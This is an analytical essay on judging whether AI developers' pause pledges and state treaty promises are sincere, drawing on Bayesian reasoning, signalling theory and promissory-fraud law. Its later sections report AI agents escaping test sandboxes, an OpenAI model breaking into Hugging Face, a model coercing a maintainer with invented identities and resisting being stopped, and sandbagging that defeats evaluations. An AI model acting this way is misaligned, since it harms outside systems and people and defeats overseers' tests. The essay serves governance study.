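# How to judge whether a safety or treaty commitment is sincere when only an irreversible breach would test it

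## Why some promises cannot be tested in time

A safety commitment is a promise to refrain from something dangerous, usually on a stated condition. Companies that develop advanced AI make such promises about the models they train and release, and states make them to one another in arms-control treaties. The promisor is the company or state that makes the promise, and the relying party is whoever must decide whether to act on it, such as a regulator, a treaty partner or a company's own board. The relying party can safely test most promises by experience. For example, a customer whose supplier delivers late can order elsewhere next time, with no lasting damage. A few promises can't be safely tested this way because a breach would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo its harm, or the advantage it gave the promisor, after discovering it. The relying party then has to decide how far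 to trust the promise before conclusive evidence exists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its AI models, contains one such promise. If a model reaches the framework's danger threshold in cybersecurity, for example by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework covers only capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

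Other developers have made similar promises. In 2024, 16 companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to a UK government press release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares 12 developers and finds that most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt. No developer scored above 50% on that item, and only OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic reached 50%. Anthropic has since changed its pause pledge.

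States make similar promises never to build certain weapons, as they do for germ weapons when they join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A treaty is legally binding and a company's framework mostly is not, but neither promise requires giving anything up at first. A developer keeps its pledge by training models as it wanted to anyway until the danger sign appears, and a state keeps its pledge by doing nothing until the weapon is within reach and looks useful. The test comes when the company's best model yet shows the danger sign and a rival is a few weeks behind, or when the state's laboratories could supply the weapon and its generals want it.

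OpenAI came close to such a day in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said the new security work came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra was only part of the reason, since another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was at the same time rewriting the framework that contained its promise, now that its models were approaching or reaching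 the critical thresholds.

The pause is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared nothing for its pledge could have given up less. But a two-week pause gives up much less than an open-ended halt would while rivals go on training. OpenAI paused again in September, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether rival laboratories keep comparable standards.

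The problem is harder with states, because the state making the promise may gain the power to ignore the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would want them to believe this whether or not it was true, because it would want to avoid a preventive war. An aggressive United States would therefore have good reason to feign restraint until it held a decisive advantage and then break its promise, when other states might have little power left to punish it. Patell and Guest do not assume that AI could confer such an advantage. Adversaries who also doubt it would need less reassurance, which is why Patell and Guest think trying to reassure them is worth considering at all.

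### Four questions about one promise

Whether to trust a promisor depends on four things: whether it means the promise now (sincerity), will have reason to keep it later (credibility), is able to keep it (capability), and has kept it so far (compliance). A promisor can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest.

A promise is sincere if whoever makes it intends, at that moment, to keep it under the stated conditions. Even a sincere intention may not last. A government might sign a weapons ban in good faith and then lose an election to a party that campaigned against it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They also apply the term to an official who stays in office but whose aims change as dominance comes within reach.

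A commitment is credible if the promisor will have reason to keep it when the time comes, whatever it intended at the start. (Patell and Guest define credibility by what adversaries believe, but add that in game theory this belief must rest on it being rational to uphold the commitment at that point.) An insincere promise can therefore be credible. For example, a company might sign a halt pledge for the publicity, and a customer might then write the pledge into a contract worth more to the company than any single model. The company would very probably keep the pledge to protect the contract, even though it never meant it.

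Discussions of promises tend to focus on motives and overlook capability. A developer may mean its pledge and have every reason to keep it, yet train a model past a danger sign because its tests missed it. In its own framework, OpenAI identifies sandbagging as one way this could happen. A model that sandbags behaves differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions, so the result is worthless. Such a breach is not a sign of bad faith, but the harm is just as great.

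Compliance, the last of the four, is often less plain than it looks. A developer whose models have never come near the danger sign has a perfect record whatever it intends. A promisor may also comply because it has no choice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi argues that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, into the right action, or the wrong one, in ways that are not obvious from outside.

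Outsiders may not even be able to confirm that a commitment was kept. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That inference is sensible, but it rests more on the penalty for lying to investors than on anything outsiders can observe about the training run. States can hide entire weapons programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after joining the ban on them.

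Some promises also have conditions that no outsider could check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The condition is a change of mind among the company's leaders. If they never announce one, an outsider cannot tell whether they never changed their minds or did so and carried on.

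### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

Larkfield, an invented developer, has pledged to halt any training run in which a stated danger sign appears, and a regulator must decide how far to rely on the pledge. Based on what it knows of Larkfield and similar companies, the regulator starts out 80% confident that the pledge is sincere. All the numbers about Larkfield are illustrative, not measurements from a real company.

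A confidence of 80% is the same thing as odds of 4 to 1: four chances that Larkfield is sincere to every one that it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is a single multiplication when one works in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the promisor is sincere than if it is not. Suppose Larkfield offers to open its training records to an outside body, and suppose 60% of sincere developers would make that offer, compared with 20% of insincere ones. The ratio is 3, so the regulator's odds that Larkfield is sincere triple from 4:1 to 12:1, a confidence of about 92%. Counting developers gives the same result. Of 100 developers like Larkfield, 80 are sincere and 48 of those make the offer, while 20 are insincere and 4 of those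 make it, which is again 12:1. If Larkfield had not made the offer, the regulator would compare the 32 sincere developers who hold back with the 16 insincere ones. Those odds are 2:1, so its confidence would drop from 80% to about 67%.

Suppose the evidence is a quiet year, in which Larkfield trains its models, the danger sign does not appear, and the company breaks no promise. All 80 sincere developers would have such a year, and so would all 20 insincere ones, because they have nothing to gain yet from a breach. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that Larkfield is sincere stay at 4 to 1. They would still be 4 to 1 after ten quiet years. On these assumptions, the regulator would have learned nothing about Larkfield's sincerity in that time, though it may well feel more comfortable.

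Economists have a pair of words for this. Sincere and insincere promisors pool when they behave alike, and separate when they behave differently. The terms come from the theory of signalling, whose best-known model is Michael Spence's account of the job market, in which employers cannot see how able an applicant is and look at costly schooling instead. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) states a version of the model in one line:

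cost of the signal to an able worker ≤ extra wage for showing it ≤ cost of the signal to a less able worker

When costs fall in that order, able workers find the signal worth acquiring and less able workers do not find it worth faking. A sincere promisor corresponds to the able worker, and the extra wage corresponds to whatever the promisor gains from being believed. But the same condition also allows a pooling equilibrium, an equilibrium being a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by deviating on their own. The right costs make separation possible without guaranteeing it, so a relying party has to look at how sincere and insincere promisors would actually behave.

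In a pool, the relying party is left with the opinion it started from. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) reports this result for people who can use AI to produce the work by which others judge their ability. AI changes how hard it is to imitate abler people, so the less able can meet the same standard of work, and whoever is judging falls back on the prior assessment. The paper also describes partial pooling, where some of the less able drop out and meeting the shared standard becomes slightly stronger evidence of ability. Something similar could happen in Larkfield's case. If 2 of the 20 insincere developers were impatient and gave themselves away early, a clean record would leave 80 sincere developers and 18 insincere ones, and the regulator's confidence would rise from 80% to just under 82%. A ratio of exactly 1 is the limiting case, in which no insincere developer gives itself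 away. How close a real promisor comes to it depends on how little an insincere one would gain by moving early, and an insincere promisor loses little by waiting when the prize is large and lies in the future.

When the danger sign does appear, sincere developers that can halt will do so, and insincere ones with enough to gain will carry on. The likelihood ratio is then far from 1, so a developer's choice is strong evidence of whether it was sincere. But if Larkfield carries on, the regulator gets that evidence only as the harm occurs or afterwards.

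### What Larkfield stands to gain and lose

The 80% measures sincerity only. Whether Larkfield will have reason to keep its pledge depends on four further quantities:

- g, the gain from breach, is what Larkfield would get by breaking the promise once.
- V, the value of continued trust, is what it expects to earn from being trusted in future, and would lose if someone detected a breach.
- d, the detection chance, is the probability that someone discovers a breach while a penalty is still possible.
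- B, the bond, is something of value, such as money, that Larkfield forfeits if an outside party finds it in breach.

A larger g gives Larkfield more reason to breach. V and B deter it only to the extent that d is high, since Larkfield loses neither if nobody discovers the breach in time. Any of the four can change after the promise is made, so a promise that is credible at first can lose its credibility by the time it matters. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem for states that applies directly here. Powerful AI could make g enormous, make a sum that is large today look trivial, and leave the promisor caring much less about whether others trust it, so that V shrinks as g grows.

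The relying party first establishes what the promisor promised and what insincerity would mean. It then asks whether a breach would be reversible, since that determines which tests anyone can safely run and how high to set the reliance threshold. This threshold is the probability of performance above which relying on the promise is better than not relying on it. Finally, the relying party considers each kind of evidence and safeguard in turn: the record of kept promises, tests that stand in for the breach, costly signals, bonds and penalties, outside audits and, between states, treaty inspection.

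## Establishing what was promised and what insincerity would mean

Before asking whether a promisor meant its promise, the relying party has to know what the promise was. Public pledges are often vague about this, so the first step is to rewrite the pledge as a short record with seven entries:

- who is making the promise
- what act they promise to do or refrain from
- what trigger brings the promise into force
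- who decides whether the trigger has occurred
- what exits would let the promisor carry on anyway
- who may amend the promise, and with how much notice
- what an outsider could observe of all this

Larkfield's pledge to halt any training run in which a stated danger sign appears covers the first three entries and leaves the other four blank. An insincere company could use any of those blanks to avoid halting. For example, its own staff might decide that the danger sign had not quite appeared, or its board might amend the pledge a week before it was due to take effect. The regulator should mark each blank as "not stated" and ask Larkfield to fill it in.

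The record also needs a date, because sincerity concerns what the promisor intended when it made the promise. Companies revise and reissue their pledges, so each version needs its own record.

### If-then commitments

Some pledges take a form that makes it easier to record what was promised. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes pledges that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and later went to work on Anthropic's policy.

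In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it. He thinks this would probably mean pausing development once warning signs appeared.

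Even a trigger as specific as this is hard to measure. Nobody could responsibly run the ideal test, which would give people without expertise the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could make and release the weapon. Karnofsky lists more practical substitutes, from laboratory work on a harmless pathogen to simple questions about biology, and says that most testing in 2024 used the simple questions. Because these are easier than the real task, a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could help someone make the weapon. Whoever chooses the test and interprets the score therefore has a lot of power over whether the promise ever takes effect.

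Karnofsky counts it as an advantage of if-then commitments that people can agree on them while disagreeing about how near the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon get their protections soon, while those who expect it never to arrive give up little beyond running tests. This is less reassuring to anyone relying on the commitment, because a company may sign thinking the trigger is remote, without ever having decided what it would do if the trigger came. Such a company isn't lying, but it hasn't formed much of an intention to keep its promise either.

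An if-then commitment can also contain an exit that is easy to miss. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which Karnofsky quotes, said that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. Because of that "or", Google could arguably keep its promise without halting anything.

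### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying new ones, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

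Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains a much narrower promise. The table compares the two records. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in the table, is a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board.

| Entry | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Pause training or delay deployment until the next level's protections are ready | Delay development and deployment, but only in two stated situations |
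| Trigger | A model reaches the warning level on Anthropic's tests | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead; or it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the trust also approving in some cases |
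| Exits | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly | When Anthropic is ahead, the delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Who may amend | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |
| What outsiders see | Test results after deployment, where possible | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions, and outside review in some cases |

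The 2023 promise was less rigid than its headline, because Anthropic could change the conditions that would make it pause, as long as it did so publicly. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It set the test thresholds low to leave a margin of safety. If a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, Anthropic would pause and study the model. If it then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and continue.

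However, Anthropic said in a footnote to the 2023 text that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The emergency exit covered cases where someone else's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic said it would use that exit only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic loosened the details of its commitment before the main promise. According to the changelog in its 2026 policy, in October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger threshold. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, and turned one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a checkpoint that would only prompt further evaluation. Yet the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*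 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company also said it believed those protections were achievable with enough investment and planning.

Nine months later, Anthropic dropped the commitment and gave several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Finally, it said that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, citing the research organisation RAND's judgment that protection against the most capable state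 attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise anyway.

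In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the drafting, argues that the later safety levels would have required Anthropic to stop developing new models, possibly for years, unless it accepted a similar slowdown for the sake of security. He also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, because admitting that they had would have triggered the pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but his point applies to any pledge whose promisor judges whether its conditions have been met. The temptation to overlook that they have been met grows with the burden of keeping the pledge.

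Critics have asked why Anthropic did not keep the pledge until it had to invoke an exit publicly. Karnofsky replies that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute change would have taught other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics also ask what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, and he answers that this revision took a year of hard work. That is a fair answer about the company's internal politics, but it is less help to an outsider, who learned of the change on the day it took effect. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions since February. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

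One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. The commenter was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility over government regulation, as they thought Anthropic's chief executive had already done.

The new version commits Anthropic to less, although outsiders will be able to see more of what the company does. They will get regular risk reports, where before they saw mainly test results, and laws such as California's SB 53 now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text forces the new reports to be good, but he hopes that comparison between companies will create that pressure.

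### How the law treats insincere promises

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who broke a promise ever meant to keep it. A broken promise is not in itself a lie, because a lie misstates a fact and a promise is about the future. But *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (Ayres and Klass, 2004) explains that a promise usually also conveys a present intention to perform it. A promisor without that intention has misrepresented a fact about itself. The English judge Lord Bowen wrote in 1885 that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American law calls this kind of misrepresentation promissory fraud.

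In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) explain how a court should look for the missing intention. Failure to perform is relevant evidence but never enough by itself, since the promisor may have changed its mind. The court also has to look at what the promisor knew, planned and did around the time of the promise. Making no preparations to perform, or breaking the promise soon afterwards although nothing had changed, would suggest that the promisor had other plans when it made the promise.

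The promisor may also have known that it could not keep the promise. Ayres and Klass give the example of *The Producers*, a film in which a producer sells investors shares adding up to more than ten times the whole show. He cannot have intended to pay every investor in full.

People sometimes say later that they never meant a promise. In one American case, a bank's representative promised an employee an incentive scheme and later testified that he had never intended to commit himself to one. The judge, Richard Posner, thought it more plausible that the man had meant the promise and then changed his mind because he was unhappy with the marketing staff. But his testimony was enough to support the jury's finding of fraud.

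Repeated failures to honour an assurance can also suggest insincerity. In a Wisconsin case, the grocery chain Red Owl told a man named Hoffman that $18,000 would set him up in a store. It later raised the figure to $24,100 and then asked for another $2,000, and he never got his store. One failed assurance might reflect a change of plan, but a series of them makes it more likely that the chain never meant the original figure or was reckless about whether it would honour it.

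Evidence can also favour the promisor. If a company believed when it made a promise that keeping it would be in its own interest, Ayres and Klass regard this as a strong sign that the company meant to keep it. Partial performance is harder to interpret, because the promisor may have been acting in good faith or prolonging a deception.

### Whether Anthropic meant its pledge in 2023

These rules come mostly from commercial disputes, but they help in judging Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the point where it would have had to pause alone, so there is no clear breach to explain. That leaves the evidence of what it knew, planned and did.

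Anthropic built new filters to block dangerous requests and activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, while still unsure whether its models needed them. Karnofsky says the company would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something very like the policy. This is good evidence that Anthropic meant the part of the promise it could keep without giving up too much. It is weaker evidence about the pause, which would have required giving up far more.

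The later levels are more awkward, because Anthropic now says it recognised early on that some of their protections would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. This does not mean Anthropic knew it could not keep its commitment, since it could always pause. But at those levels, it was in effect promising to pause unless governments stepped in. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written in response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, also treats the 2023 policy as a commitment to pause.

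Karnofsky, by contrast, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies and that he does not want responsible developers to slow down alone. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His statements are hard to reconcile with what the company told the British government, but he only joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and was not describing its leaders' intentions in 2023.

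Those leaders may have privately intended to pause only if their rivals did. Ayres and Klass allow a promisor some unstated conditions, provided it has no special reason to expect them to arise and they are not especially important to the bargain. It was easy to foresee that rivals would carry on, and their doing so was central to what a developer would lose by pausing, so leaving that condition unstated would have made the promise misleading. METR had publicly suggested in 2023 that developers could include an exception in case rivals were reckless, as long as they announced that they were using it. Anthropic's emergency exception was narrower. But nothing in the policy texts or in Anthropic's later account shows that its leaders privately intended in 2023 to pause only if rivals did.

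The May 2025 edition raises more doubt than the original, because the company restated the commitment although Karnofsky had been pushing for three months to drop it. Ayres and Klass tell courts to look for this kind of short gap between the last assurance and its abandonment. But Karnofsky was only one employee, and his campaign took a year, which suggests that the company had not already decided to drop the commitment when it restated it.

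On this evidence, a change of mind is more likely than a lie. It is also quite possible that Anthropic had not firmly decided in 2023 what it would do if its rivals raced ahead.

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that Larkfield is sincere, and Larkfield then drops its pledge before the danger sign appears. Suppose also that 20% of sincere developers would do this, compared with 40% of insincere ones. Of 100 developers like Larkfield, 16 of the 80 sincere ones and 8 of the 20 insincere ones would drop their pledges. Since 16 of those 24 are sincere, the regulator's confidence that Larkfield had been sincere should fall from 80% to about 67%.

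But an insincere developer might not bother to withdraw a pledge that doesn't constrain it until the danger sign appears. If only 10% of insincere developers withdrew, the odds would be 16 to 2, and the regulator's confidence that the developer had been sincere would rise to about 89%. Withdrawal leaves the regulator without a pledge to rely on, but whether it counts for or against past sincerity depends on whether insincere developers would rather drop a promise openly or keep it and break it later.

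### Insincerity without a broken promise

A promisor can also be insincere without breaking its word. Ayres and Klass imagine that Leona agrees either to buy Donald's land for $100,000 within a year or to pay him $5,000. She does not intend to buy. She is building a shopping mall next door and wants to stop Donald from selling to a competitor. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed. Yet she has misled Donald, who charged her less because he thought there was a fair chance she would buy, and who may have lost his other buyer for good.

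The example depends on the difference between not intending to do something and intending not to do it. Someone who buys an option need not have decided to use it, and Donald could not complain if Leona had been undecided. But she had already decided against buying, and by making the deal she implied that she had not. Ayres and Klass argue that every promise implies at least that the promisor has not already decided against performing.

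A company could likewise publish a safety pledge to pause, intending all along to amend it just before it took effect. If it followed its own amendment procedure, it would never be in breach. A regulator that had held off making rules because of the pledge would, like Donald, have given up something real in the meantime. Leona paid $5,000 for her option, but a company that can amend its own pledge pays nothing for one.

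Most safety pledges are not contracts, but that does not necessarily excuse a party that never meant to keep them. Ayres and Klass argue that the law should often punish insincere promises even when it would not enforce them. They make an exception for "puff", claims so exaggerated that nobody could reasonably rely on them. A detailed policy that a company presents to governments would be hard to pass off as puff.

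### Intention and the chance of performance

Ayres and Klass go further in their 2006 proposals, arguing that a promisor's intention matters to the other side only as evidence of how likely performance is. Unless the context suggests otherwise, they would have courts treat a promise as a claim that performance is at least 50% likely. A claimant could then show that the promise was misleading with evidence that the real chance was lower, such as the promisor's record of past breaches.

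One objection is that this replaces intention with a forecast. It would be strange to call a developer insincere when it fully intends to halt, only because its tests are poor or its investors would revolt. Ayres and Klass partly answer this by calling a promise fraudulent only if the promisor knew the claim was false or did not care whether it was true, and treating honest overconfidence as a lesser wrong. They also accept that some intentions count for less than others, as when a habitual opium smoker plans to quit and a dutiful roommate plans to do the dishes.

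The objection is right about what sincerity means, which is a reason to distinguish sincerity from credibility. But Ayres and Klass are right that the relying party ultimately needs to know how likely the promisor is to perform.

Their 50% default would be far too low for a promise whose breach could kill thousands of people. Another of their rules suits such promises better. Unless the promisor warns otherwise, its promise implies that it does not believe performance is too unlikely for the other side to rely on wisely. How likely performance needs to be then depends on how much a breach would harm the relying party, as with the reliance threshold.

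### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to answer these questions years later. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was one of its main early donors. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had won his support by promising to keep it a nonprofit. OpenAI denied ever promising this. The two sides therefore disagreed about the most basic point, what OpenAI had promised to do, before any question of intention arose.

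The evidence included private records from OpenAI's early years, such as the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. In 2017 Brockman wrote that it would have been a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they turned it into a for-profit business three months later. Courts seldom get such direct evidence of what someone making a promise was thinking, and Musk could not have seen it when deciding whether to donate. But Brockman may have been describing a plan to mislead Musk, or explaining to himself why they should not make a promise they might not keep.

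The trial ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had brought his claims too late. That left the merits undecided, including whether OpenAI had made the promise and, if so, whether it had meant it.

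## How reversibility decides whether a test can be run

A relying party can safely test a pledge by experience only if it could catch a breach and stop it before the harm became permanent. Whether it could depends on three lengths of time:

- detection time, from the start of a breach until the relying party discovers it
- response time, from that discovery until the relying party has stopped the breach and contained the damage
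- time to permanence, from the start of the breach until nobody can undo its harm or the advantage it gave the promisor

A breach can serve as a test only if

detection time + response time < time to permanence

When this holds, the relying party has what arms-control specialists call timely detection. Nuclear inspectors plan similarly, working back from how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb.

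Schwartau, a writer on computer security, proposed a rule of this kind for networks. He considers a system secure if its protection would last longer than the defenders need to detect and respond to an attack. His example is a jewellery shop. One blow breaks the window, so it offers no protection, but the alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police about two minutes later. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and its owner has to ask how much a thief could take in that time. Schwartau advises network administrators to assume that their own protection lasts no time at all, because nobody knows how well it would withstand a new attack. The time to permanence of a new AI capability is just as uncertain, so a relying party should also assume it is short.

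Suppose Larkfield trained a model past the danger sign. The regulator reads the company's training reports every 30 days and needs 10 days to obtain an order stopping the run. If the model would be ready for use after 60 days, and could do permanent harm from then on, the regulator has 20 days to spare. But if Larkfield leaves the danger sign out of one report, detection could take 60 days and the regulator would be too late. An insincere promisor has a strong reason to hide a breach, so the relevant detection time is how long it would take to catch a hidden one.

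### Which AI actions anyone can undo

The result of applying the rule depends on what an AI developer promises not to do. Several promises a developer might make concern a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Action | What can stop it | What nobody can undo | Can a breach serve as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering hosted access | The developer withdraws the model | What users have already learned or done with it | Often, if misuse takes time to cause serious harm |
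| Using a model internally | The developer switches it off | What the model has already done to outside systems | Sometimes, if someone is watching closely |
| Continuing a training run | The developer stops the run and deletes the model | What the staff learned from it | Sometimes, if the run stops before the model can do harm |
| Letting thieves take the weights | Security staff interrupt the copying | The thieves' copy | Only if staff interrupt it in time |
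| Publishing the weights | Nothing, once others have copies | Every copy | No |

When a developer hosts a model on its own computers, users send it requests without holding the weights. The developer can then monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the answers it has already given, so someone who had obtained instructions for a weapon would still have them.

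Internal use is just as easy to stop, but much harder for an outsider to see. Even the developer may be slow to notice a problem. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July, about eight days after the intrusion began, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI could switch off its own agents, but the intrusion had already ended by then.

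The definition of permanence includes the promisor's advantage because that advantage can last even when a breach harms nobody. If Larkfield continued a training run for two weeks past the danger sign and then deleted the model, it might have harmed nobody. But its researchers would still remember which methods worked, and the regulator could not easily confirm that they had kept no copy. A regulator concerned only with public safety might call that breach reversible, but a rival developer that had halted its own run because it trusted Larkfield would disagree, since Larkfield would keep what it had learned.

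Theft differs from the other actions because the developer doesn't choose it, though a developer that promised strong security and never paid for it has still broken its word. Old records of computer break-ins suggest that the thieves would usually get away before anyone noticed. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, studied a public database of breaches up to 2016. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the attack. They discovered about a third of the attacks within 60 days, but one took six years, the longest recorded delay. Only four incidents had exact times for both the discovery and the removal of data. In all four, the data was taken before the attack was discovered. In one of them, the thieves took the data after 2 days and the victim discovered the attack after 15.

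Four incidents are a small sample, and none involved AI weights. Weights are large files, and a developer may guard them more closely than a shop guards its customer records. Still, a relying party shouldn't count on a developer to catch a thief before the copying is finished.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a step that can't be reversed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues call it "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), because a developer can keep a model closed and open it later, but can never undo the opening. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they had. Those people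 can also remove its safeguards without OpenAI or anyone else necessarily knowing. A developer can therefore test a model before publishing its weights, but can't publish them as a trial and then withdraw them.

The size of the harm matters as well as its permanence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Publishing a model weaker than several already available is irreversible, but it may add almost no danger. A relying party would lose little if a developer broke a promise not to publish such a model.

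### When a contained test is not contained

Running a test in a sealed environment, where a breach can't reach anything real, can lengthen the time to permanence. In 2026, however, several AI evaluations reached real systems outside their intended limits.

OpenAI (2026) described two of these cases in August. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated networks. It had given them internet access to download tools, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use that access. Some agents went beyond the simulation. An OpenAI model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though there was no sign that anyone's system contacted it. The evaluation began on 25 July. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, after its monitoring picked up unusual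 data transfers, and contained it within about an hour.

In the other case, the security firm Irregular meant to run its tests offline and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them one. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to match a real website's address, and the model broke into that site.

The institute's response time was excellent, but detection could take up to three days, long enough for an agent to do a lot online. An agent may also resist being stopped. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in another test by the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to persuade the model to abandon the attack, even after telling it that the people involved were real.

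Critics of the companies attribute many of these events to poor security, which better procedures could fix. They may well be right, but anyone planning a test has to work with existing procedures. Before starting, planners should assume the test could escape, estimate the three times for an escape, and have someone ready to shut it down.

### The test window

The relying party also has to learn something from a breach. If the temptation is too small, even an insincere promisor will keep its word, and if it is too large, the breach may do irreparable harm. The temptations between these limits form a test window. The following model illustrates this window with invented numbers and is not an established result.

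Suppose detection is certain and there is no bond. An insincere Larkfield that breaks its pledge gains g and loses V, the value of continued trust, so it will break the pledge only if

g > V

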